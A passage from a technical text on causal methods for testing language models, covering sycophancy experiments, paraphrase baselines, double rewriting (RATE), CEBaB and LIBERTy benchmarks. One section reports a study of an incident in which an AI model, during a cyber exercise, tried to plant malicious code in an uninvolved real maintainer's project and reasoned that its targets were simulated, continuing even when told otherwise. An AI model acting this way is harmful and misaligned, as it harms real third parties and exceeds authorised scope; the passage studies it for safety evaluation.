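The interactions explain one of the weak results in the table. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial had β₄ = 0.103 and β_S₄ = −0.537 for accepting the wrong answer. It multiplied the odds of acceptance by e^(2 × (0.103 + 0.537)) = 3.6 under the accuracy-first system prompt and by e^(2 × (0.103 − 0.537)) = 0.42 under the satisfaction-first prompt. The main effect is close to zero because it averages these two opposite effects. An experiment with only one system prompt would have found only one of them.

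An and colleagues clustered their standard errors by question, but they used only one wording for each style. Their results for reality denial may depend on that wording, because it included an explicit instruction to answer as if the user were right. A model that then accepts the user's wrong answer may be following the instruction instead of giving in to pressure. The design would also have allowed the researchers to estimate whether insults have more effect when combined with orders, but they left interactions between the four styles out of the regression.

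### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into the project of an uninvolved software maintainer. It had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

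*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, the model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns. The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

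The clarifications made no visible difference to the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Preparing further steps counted as continuing. The 95% confidence intervals are about 86–100% and 3–31%, so the prohibition had a large effect.

These intervals cover only the random variation between runs, because every run started from the same incident. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The behaviour therefore occurs beyond this one transcript, but that evaluation did not test the effect of the clarifications.

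The experiment changed what the summary said about the maintainer, but it may not have changed what the model believed. If the model didn't believe the clarifications, we can learn little from the result about how it would treat someone it thought was real. Psychologists use a *manipulation check* to test whether a treatment changed participants' beliefs as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar by questioning the model separately, starting from the same summaries. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. This suggests that the model had registered the information and attacked anyway.

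But the answers changed during the attack. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. A second model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and for one in only one run. Mythos 5 often justified its answer by noting that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though projects run by people often contain these too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task over those the evidence supports.

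Neither set of answers establishes what the model believed while it was acting. Asking a question changes the prompt and may produce a judgement that plays no part in the model's behaviour when nobody asks. The gap between answers and behaviour also depended on the question's wording. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three.

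Another complication is that the replay was a simulation, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right. The possibility of simulated results was mentioned in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 9% of runs, but the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it showed too much awareness of the simulation.

The summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may have been following its earlier plan regardless of what it believed about the maintainer. A factorial replay that includes or omits the plan and the clarifications independently could test this.

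## Separating the intended change from the side effects of editing

Even in a randomised experiment, the two versions of a prompt may differ in more than the concept under study. If an editor changes the patient's gender by turning "Mr Lee came with his wife" into "Ms Lee came with her husband", three words change, and the model may react to them for reasons unrelated to gender.

### One concept, many wordings

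An edit like this is a *compound treatment*, because it combines the change of interest with one particular way of making it. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss the same problem in surgery. If three surgeons of unequal skill perform an operation, a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery instead of one. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome when the treatment has the value a and comes in version k. If the version makes no difference, then

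Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

and "the outcome under surgery" has a single meaning. This condition is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. When it fails, the effect of surgery depends on who operates.

The average over surgeons can still be useful to a patient who can't choose the surgeon. Similarly, a hospital can't choose how its doctors mention a patient's gender. Suppose that changing a man to a woman lowers a model's urgency rating by 1 point if the note uses a pronoun and by 3 points if it uses a title, but raises it by 1 point if the note mentions a spouse. In a hospital where these wordings make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the notes, the average effect is −0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −1.2. In a hospital where they make up 20%, 20% and 60%, it is −0.2, although the model is the same. A report of "the effect of gender" therefore has to state which mix of wordings the average covers.

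*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of an experiment in which voters read descriptions of political candidates. Many sentences could tell them that a candidate served in the military, and the researchers can randomise the sentence but not the military service itself. The researchers know which sentence each voter read, whereas medical records often don't show which version of a treatment a patient received. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) represents these versions as latent components of a statistical model.

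A researcher can narrow the treatment to a single wording or test many wordings, but neither shows how much any edit of the same size would have changed the output.

### Paraphrases as a baseline

*Compared to What?* measures this general sensitivity by paraphrasing the same prompts. On 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, and paraphrasing changed 14.1% (p = 0.27). For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04).

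The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in patients' messages, Llama 3.1 8B reversed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases. When they changed 60%, it did so in 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect, while a thorough rewrite could falsely appear to have an effect if the paraphrase changed only one word. The researchers had GPT-5.2 attempt each paraphrase up to 50 times, stopping when the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target.

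Each prompt p then has an edited version p′ and a paraphrased version p″. For some measure d of how much the output changes, the analyst computes

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

for every prompt and tests whether the mean of Δ is greater than zero.

The simplest choice of d is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't, but this misses changes that leave the most probable answer in place. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 95% for the original prompt, 85% after the gender swap and 92% after the paraphrase. The answer is "yes" all three times, so Δ is zero. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities themselves:

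JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. In the example, it is 0.021 for the gender swap and 0.003 for the paraphrase, so Δ = 0.018. In the simulations in *Compared to What?*, it usually detected moderate effects, while flip rates detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. But it requires the probabilities of the possible answers. Some companies don't provide these, and there is no useful equivalent for long, open-ended answers.

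The researchers also checked that the method can detect a large effect. They swapped the gender terms and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year instead had almost no effect on the answers.

### The MedPerturb reanalysis

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, concluded that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. They had Llama 3 8B edit 100 patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding expressive words such as "wow". Four models and a group of 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as a lab test.

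The study measured stability by the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit, which is higher when one set of answers better predicts the other. This is a poor measure when almost all the answers are the same, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy (a measure of variety) of the answers. A model that says "yes" to 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer has a mutual information of only 0.08 bits. Clinicians who say "yes" to half the patients and change 20% of their answers, equally in both directions, have 0.28 bits, so they appear more stable. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended extra resources, so this imbalance may partly explain why their stability differed from the clinicians'.

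*Compared to What?* repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models with matched paraphrases as the baseline. It ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for the expressive-language edit in the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, that edit flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. None of the gender tests was significant.

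These results weaken the claim that the models were reacting to gender in particular. They don't show whether models react to edits in general more than clinicians do, because no clinicians read the paraphrases.

Random variation between runs would have been too weak a baseline. The researchers also ran each prompt ten times and compared the effects of the edits with that variation. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the unchanged prompt did. Two of these were gender swaps in the 70B model. But 12 of the 14 did not differ significantly from paraphrasing. Some of this gap may come from the tests, since the comparison with repeated runs used a different statistic and was less strict.

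Matching the paraphrases to the edits worked well for small edits and badly for large ones. For 98% of the gender edits, the paraphrase came within the tolerance. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within it, and the rest changed too little text. Nearly all of these larger edits were style edits. A paraphrase that changes too little text makes the edit's effect look larger by comparison, so the poor matching can't explain the nonsignificant results, but it may have contributed to the five significant ones.

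### What a null result leaves open

A nonsignificant result in this test means that the researchers did not detect a larger change after the gender swap than after a paraphrase. Gender may still have an effect, since a test with 100 patients can miss modest effects. Paraphrasing a medical text can also shift the emphasis from one symptom to another, and the effect of the gender swap then has to exceed the effect of a real change in meaning.

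The test also ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose paraphrases move a model's log-odds of "yes" up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and changing a man to a woman has the same random effect but also lowers the log-odds by 0.3 every time. The typical (root-mean-square) size of the change rises only from 1 to √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.04. With 100 prompts, a comparison of sizes would rarely detect this increase, but a test of the mean would usually detect the shift of −0.3, which has a standard error of 0.1. The shift affects women as a group because it remains when the random effects average out over many patients.

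*Compared to What?* does test direction in an experiment with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, in which the model has to name the person's profession. It fits the regression

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is now the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. The variable dᵢ is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. For Qwen3-32B, β was −0.49, far too large for chance to explain. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. Because the sample contains equal numbers of men and women, any side effect that shifts all the swapped biographies equally cancels out of β.

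The results on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, are harder to interpret. The researchers compared 14 demographic profiles with that of a white 60-year-old man. When the person was Black, the log-odds of "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B rose by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 profiles differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline, but these tests compared only the sizes of the changes. If paraphrases moved the log-odds just as far but in random directions, a consistent preference for one group could produce the same null result. Comparing the mean shifts after the profile change and after the paraphrase would show whether the profile change had a consistent effect that paraphrasing did not.

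### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues try to remove the side effects from the estimate instead of testing against them. They have GPT-4o rewrite a text to add or remove an attribute, but it often corrects typos too, even though they tell it to change nothing else. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the result to undo the attribute change, and compares the two rewrites.

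One of their examples comes from the experiment with typos in film reviews that begin with a vowel. The treatment is the opening vowel, and the outcome is the score from a reward model:

| Version | First word | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the reward model's score. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Neither rewrite has typos, so correcting them no longer affects the difference.

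To see when this works in general, let w be the attribute, z the features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ the features that it may change, such as typos. RATE relies on two assumptions:

1. The rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute.
2. The reward is a sum, R = A(w, z) + B(ξ), so the effect of the attribute does not depend on ξ.

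Take a text that has the attribute. Let ξ₀ be the changeable features of the original, ξ₁ those of the rewrite and ξ₂ those of the second rewrite. Then:

Single: R(original) − R(rewrite) = A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁)

Double: R(second rewrite) − R(rewrite) = A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)

By assumption 2, A(1, z) − A(0, z) is the true effect for this text. By assumption 1, ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, so B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁) averages to zero over many texts. B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁) need not average to zero, because a person wrote the original and a model wrote the rewrite. This difference is −2.0 in the film review.

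When a text lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so RATE subtracts the second rewrite's reward from the first's. It then averages the differences over texts with and without the attribute, weighting each group by its size.

The same algebra shows when a single rewrite is enough. Let b₁ be the average of B(original) − B(rewrite) among texts with the attribute, b₀ the average among texts without it, and p the share of texts with it. The bias of the single-rewrite estimate is

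p · b₁ − (1 − p) · b₀

The errors cancel if the two groups are the same size and contain the same number of typos, but not if typos are more common in one group. That imbalance also confounds a plain comparison of existing texts.

### How RATE performed

The typo experiment matches this prediction. When Reber and colleagues misspelt a larger share of the words in the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

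Both methods gave near-zero estimates of length's effect on a sentiment classifier when long and short reviews were positive equally often. As the share of long reviews that were positive rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, but the double-rewrite estimate did not.

A further test used 5,148 answers with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on the reward model's score, but it should stay the same when only the mix of answers changes. As helpfulness and complexity became more correlated in the sample, the naive estimate rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. This shows that changes in the sample have little effect on the double-rewrite estimate, but it could still be wrong by a constant amount.

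For three widely used reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several biases of another, including its preference for length. The improvement on length was smaller under RATE than under the naive method, and the RATE estimates indicate that the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations.

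*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used double rewriting to test four other reward models and three models acting as judges. It reports that the models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, and that their preferences on length often conflicted with those of human raters. This doesn't necessarily contradict RATE's results, because the two studies used different versions of the same treatment. The longer answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* contained redundant phrases, whereas Reber and colleagues had only asked for a longer answer, which GPT-4o could also produce by adding information.

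Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, or 0.12 cents per rewrite. The second rewrite roughly doubles the cost of generating text.

### When the errors do not cancel

Assumption 1 fails when the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on sentiment but rises by 0.05 points per word, and GPT-4o writes positive reviews of 120 words and negative ones of 100 words, whatever the length of the original. A 100-word positive review becomes a 100-word negative one, and then a 120-word positive one. The single-rewrite estimate is correctly zero, but the second rewrite introduces an error, making the double-rewrite estimate 20 × 0.05 = 1.

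There is some evidence that rewriters behave differently when adding an attribute than when removing it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed it. With a method that guides the rewriter with evidence, the averages were 9.60 and 9.32. These scores don't measure whether rewriting errors affect a reward model, but they are a reason to check each direction separately.

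One of RATE's published samples shows a more obvious failure. The original answer lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree "is unable to" do those things. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The single and double estimates are almost the same, at 0.068 and 0.070, but the rewrite changed a factual claim as well as the sentiment. Because that change occurs only in the negative version, a second rewrite can't cancel it. Agreement between the two estimates therefore doesn't prove that the rewrites were good.

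Assumption 2 fails when the side effects interact with the attribute. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to positive reviews without typos and 0 to everything else, and all the reviews in the sample contain typos. Changing the sentiment of these reviews while keeping their typos would not change their scores. But after GPT-4o corrects the typos, the positive versions score 1 and the negative versions score 0. RATE therefore estimates an effect of 1, which is correct for reviews without typos but not for the reviews in the sample.

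The method also needs an attribute that makes sense for every text. Two rewrites for sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to look for such cases and use only datasets in which the attribute is well defined.

### Choosing between the two remedies

A paraphrase baseline is most useful when the outcome measures the size of a change, such as the share of answers that flip, because the random effects of wording then add up instead of cancelling. RATE is most useful when the outcome has a direction and the rewriter repeatedly makes the same unwanted change. RATE gives an estimate in the units of the outcome, whereas the paraphrase test shows only whether the edit had more effect than the baseline.

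RATE can't separate a concept from the words that express it. If a program changes every "he" to "she" and then changes them back, the second rewrite is identical to the original. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are therefore the same, and both include any effect of the word "she" that has nothing to do with gender. For such edits, a researcher needs paraphrases or several ways of expressing gender.

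A paraphrase baseline accounts only for side effects that the paraphrases share with the edits. If the paraphrases of the film review had left its typos in place, the 2-point gain from correcting them would still have looked like an effect of the opening vowel. A researcher who uses a language model for the edits should therefore use the same model for the paraphrases and check that it makes similar corrections in both.

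Later methods try to detect or absorb the side effects. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) labels the concepts in each proposed rewrite and rejects the rewrite if too many concepts other than the target have changed. Its worked example allows one such change. The check also covers only the concepts on its list, while RATE can cancel a side effect that nobody has named.

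*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to represent attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model. A separate term captures whatever the controlled rewrites have in common, which keeps it out of the representations of length and confidence. Like RATE, this deals with changes that occur in every rewrite. A change that occurs only when the rewriter lengthens a text could still end up in the representation of length.

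Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use rewrites to find out which surface features sway a panel of judge models, and discard rewrites that fail automatic checks for preserved content. They prove a bound on the error of the resulting correction:

error ≤ 2(ρ + ε) / λ

Here ε is the sampling error, ρ is the systematic error, and λ is the strength of the judges' response to the surface features. Collecting more pairs of texts reduces ε but not ρ. If the rewrites consistently change the quality of an answer along with its formatting, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

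## Testing both approaches against known effects

To measure how wrong a method is, researchers need texts for which they already know the effect. A narrow confidence interval doesn't prove that an estimate is right, and neither does stability when the mix of texts changes, which was the main evidence for rewriting twice. CEBaB and LIBERTy both supply known effects, called *reference effects*, but their results differ on whether matching or editing is more accurate.

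### Human edits as the reference

CEBaB's editors edited restaurant reviews to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or not mentioned. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

For a review x and its edited version x′, the individual effect on a model f is

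e = f(x′) − f(x)

Here f(x) is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating, so e is a list of five changes. If a model were certain of four stars for the lobster review and certain of two stars after the food became terrible, the effect would be e = (0, 1, 0, −1, 0). A method that has not seen the edited review produces an estimate ê. Its error is the distance between e and ê, averaged over all pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

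L2 distance = ‖e − ê‖

Cosine distance = 1 − (e · ê) / (‖e‖ ‖ê‖)

Difference in magnitude = | ‖e‖ − ‖ê‖ |

where ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cosine distance compares only directions and the difference in magnitude compares only sizes, while the L2 distance depends on both. Suppose the method expects the lobster review to fall to three stars, so that ê = (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). Its L2 error is 1.41 and its cosine error is 0.5, but its error in magnitude is zero.

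The estimates are tested against the effect on the model, which can differ from the effect on people. Changing a review's description of the service from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average. It raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the reviews, by 1.42 stars.

Three of the methods that Abraham and colleagues compared use only unedited reviews. The unadjusted difference subtracts the model's mean output for reviews with bad food from its mean output for reviews with good food. The regression predicts the model's output from the labels of all four aspects, then compares the predictions for good and bad food. The substitution baseline, a simple form of matching, uses a real review with the labels that the edited one would have. For the lobster review with terrible food, it could use any review with bad food, good decor,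 bad service and no mention of noise. Classifiers supplied the labels for both the regression and the substitution.

The errors for BERT were:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unadjusted difference | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Regression on all concepts | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Substituted review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Adjusting for the other aspects helped on every measure. Abraham and colleagues report that substitution did best overall. It clearly led on magnitude, but the regression had the lower L2 error. But when BERT only had to classify reviews as positive or negative, substitution had an L2 error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the regression and 0.51 for the unadjusted difference.

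Averaging can explain part of the disagreement between the measures. Suppose bad food lowers half the reviews from four stars to two and the other half from five to three. A method that always predicts the average effect has an L2 error of 1. A method that picks one of the two effects at random has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its mean error is also 1. But the random pick always has the correct magnitude, while the average effect is too small by 0.41. The magnitude measure therefore favours substitution over methods that average, even when the substituted review is a poor match.

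The reference is noisy, so even a perfect method would have some error. For 176 edits, a second worker received the same review and goal, and the two results usually differed by at most one star. Human references are also expensive. Workers received 25 cents per edit and 35 cents for every ten texts they labelled or rated. With five labellers and five raters per text, the 12,790 edits cost about $7,700 including labels and ratings. One edit cost about 200 times as much as one of the GPT-4o rewrites in RATE.

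### Model-written counterfactuals on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues had language models write the missing version of each review and compared this with several kinds of matching. They tested 24 changes, six for each aspect, on five models. The table gives the mean of the three distances:

| Source of the counterfactual | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
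| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching on a representation trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Substituted review with the same labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching on a representation trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching on the propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every model-written version had a lower error than every form of matching. The best matcher used a representation that Gat and colleagues trained to place each review closer to versions in which ChatGPT had changed only the intended aspect, and further from versions in which it had changed another aspect. This matcher was limited mainly by having only about 730 reviews to choose from. When the researchers added the human edits to this pool, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

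Matching on the propensity score did worse than choosing at random from the reviews with the new value, probably because reviewers usually state whether the food was good, so the scores of reviews with different values barely overlap.

When used to pick a single match, the representation trained to predict star ratings did no better than a random choice. If a review describing bad food has the same rating as a similar one describing good food, something else must make up for the food, perhaps friendlier service. Matching on the rating therefore adjusts for a consequence of the treatment.

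Gat and colleagues also prove that approximate counterfactuals are *order-faithful*. If the expected estimate for one change is larger than for another, the true average effect is larger too. The proof assumes that the model's output on the approximate text x̃ differs from its output on the true counterfactual x* only by an error with a mean of zero:

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The errors then cancel out over many texts. But if an editor makes the same unwanted change every time, such as correcting typos, the mean error may not be zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

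T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT, but it succeeded after learning from CEBaB's own human edits. This also raises a question about the benchmark, because a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating the editors, whether or not their edits are true counterfactuals.

Gat and colleagues found the same ranking on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, where they varied the writer's apparent age, gender and job. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, while the matching methods had errors of 0.59 to 0.66. However, GPT-4 had written the reference texts, so the test again compared one editor with another. The matching methods could also draw only on tweets about other subjects, which made good matches harder to find.

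### Computing the counterfactual in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues replaced the editor with a set of equations. In their CV data, education E and work experience W follow

E = round(0.4 · (R + A + G) + ε_E)

W = round(0.5 · A + 0.3 · E + ε_W)

with results outside the available categories moved to the nearest one. R is a code for race from 0 to 3, A is the age group from 0 to 2, and G is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. E ranges from high school (0) to a doctorate (3), and W from 2–5 years (0) to 11–25 years (2).

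Take a 40-year-old white woman, with R = 2, A = 1 and G = 0, and suppose the program draws ε_E = 0.2 and ε_W = 0.5. The equations give E = round(1.4) = 1, a bachelor's degree, and W = round(1.3) = 1, or 6–10 years of experience. GPT-4o writes her CV from these values, a persona and a template. The counterfactual CV then takes three steps:

1. *Abduction* recovers the noise behind the original. The program has recorded ε_E, ε_W, the persona and the template, so it only has to look them up.
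2. *Action* sets G to 1.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything that depends on G. Education becomes round(1.8) = 2, a master's degree, and experience becomes round(1.6) = 2, or 11–25 years. GPT-4o then writes the CV again with the new values and the same persona and template.

GPT-4o runs at temperature zero in both cases. Otherwise, random word choices would make the two CVs differ in ways unrelated to the applicant's gender.

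LIBERTy has three datasets, with texts averaging more than 300 words. The first contains 998 pairs of CV statements, from which a model rates the applicant. The second has 1,317 pairs of interviews between nurses and a personnel department, from which the model predicts whether the nurse will experience verbal or physical violence. This dataset's causal graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. The third has 932 pairs of posts to a medical forum, and the model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from seven symptoms. Here the label comes first in the causal graph because the disease causes the symptoms.

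Toker and colleagues scored each method by the mean of CEBaB's three distances and by a new *order score*. The order score is the share of output classes for which the method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. If changing an applicant's education raises the probability of the top label by 0.3 and changing their age raises it by 0.1, estimates of 0.05 and 0.02 are too small but in the right order.

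They tested three small models fine-tuned on LIBERTy texts, along with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which only received instructions. Averaged over models and datasets, the results were:

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a representation fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
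| Matching on a general sentence representation | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This reverses the ranking on CEBaB. Ties may have lowered the order score for the edits, which looks like the result of guessing. For Llama 3.1 on the medical data, the score was 0.10, far below the 0.5 that random guesses would get without ties. If neither of two edits changes the model's output, the estimated difference is exactly zero, which agrees with neither a positive nor a negative reference. Many of Gemini's edits may therefore have had no effect on Llama's diagnosis.

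### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues suggest that model-written edits did well on CEBaB because people and language models both edit by changing as little of the text as possible. The LIBERTy references instead come from the process that generated the data. This explanation fits the success of T5 and the results on the tweets. But the LIBERTy references differ from human edits in two respects, and either could account for the reversal.

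One is that changing one attribute can change others. LIBERTy's references include these further changes, such as the effect of gender on education, but CEBaB's do not. An editor who changes only the stated gender leaves them out, and language models do not reliably add them. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken a patient's cough and told it that coughing can affect a sore throat, one version left the throat almost as sore and another made it milder.

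The medical data are evidence against propagation as the main reason the edits did poorly. Only two of the seven symptoms, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect another symptom (headache). For the other five, changing the symptom and holding everything else fixed gives the same list of symptoms as letting the change propagate. Yet the edits did worst on these data, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36. Matching on concept labels also aims to hold the other concepts fixed, so it has the same disadvantage as a minimal edit, but it beat the edits on all three datasets.

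A comparison of four prompts on the CV data supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The error was 0.57 with the prompt that told Gemini which concepts were mediators and which were confounders, and 0.54 with the prompt meant to fix every other concept. Toker and colleagues describe the mediator prompt as the best, although the "fix all" prompt had the lower error. As printed, the "fix all" prompt allows changes to causally linked concepts, so it does not cleanly isolate the direct effect. All four prompts had much higher error than the best matcher.

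The other difference is who wrote the texts. GPT-4o wrote both the references and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits. If GPT-4o describes applicants with a master's degree in a characteristic way, a matched CV will share that style with the reference, but Gemini's edit may not. The three fine-tuned models had also learned from GPT-4o's texts, so an edit in another style could affect their outputs in unexpected ways. Averaging the published errors separately for fine-tuned and instructed models gives some support to this explanation:

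| Data | Fine-tuned models: edits | Fine-tuned models: best matcher | Instructed models: edits | Instructed models: best matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Medical | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| CVs | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

On the CV data, the advantage of matching disappears for the models that had not learned from GPT-4o's texts. For GPT-4o, the edits had a lower error (0.43) than any form of matching. But on the medical data, matching's advantage is even larger for the same models, so shared authorship can't be the whole explanation. Gemini may have made poor edits there. GPT-4o often spreads a symptom over several sentences about work and hobbies, and a minimal edit could leave traces of it.

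The best matcher's result is partly specific to the models tested. Its representation comes from DeBERTa, which is also one of the models under study, and its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o. A similar approach failed on CEBaB, where matching on a representation trained to predict the label did no better than chance. Matching on the label makes sense in LIBERTy's medical data because the disease is a confounder, a common cause of the symptoms. In the CV and violence data, the label is a consequence of the concepts, as in CEBaB, but the matcher still performed best. Neither study explains why the matcher worked on these datasets when a similar approach failed on CEBaB.

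Averaging over several matches probably played only a small part. LIBERTy's matching methods each use three matches, but on CEBaB, averaging even ten lowered the best matcher's error by only 0.06.

To separate the explanations, someone could have two different language models each write two references for every text in a set, one changing only the target concept and the other also including the consequences of that change. The scores would then show how much of the reversal is due to propagation and how much to shared authorship.

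### Erasing a concept inside the model

Instead of changing the text, a researcher can intervene on the numbers that represent it inside the model. *Concept erasure* looks for the directions in this internal representation that reveal the concept's value, then removes them. If h(x) is the representation and h′(x) is what remains, the estimated effect of removing the concept is

ê = f(h′(x)) − f(h(x))

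where f is now the part of the model that turns the representation into an output. One method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept, removes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats the process. In the tests by Abraham and colleagues, the classifiers were reduced to guessing after four or five rounds. LEACE removes all linearly detectable information about the concept in one calculation, changing the representation as little as possible. CausaLM goes further and trains a second version of the model that cannot recognise the concept but still recognises a chosen confounder.

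On CEBaB, INLP estimated the direction of effects on BERT about as well as substitution did, with a cosine error of 0.59. But its magnitude error was 0.73, worse than random guessing. For GPT-2, its cosine error was 1.00, the same as random guessing. CausaLM's errors for BERT were 0.78 for direction and 0.68 for magnitude.

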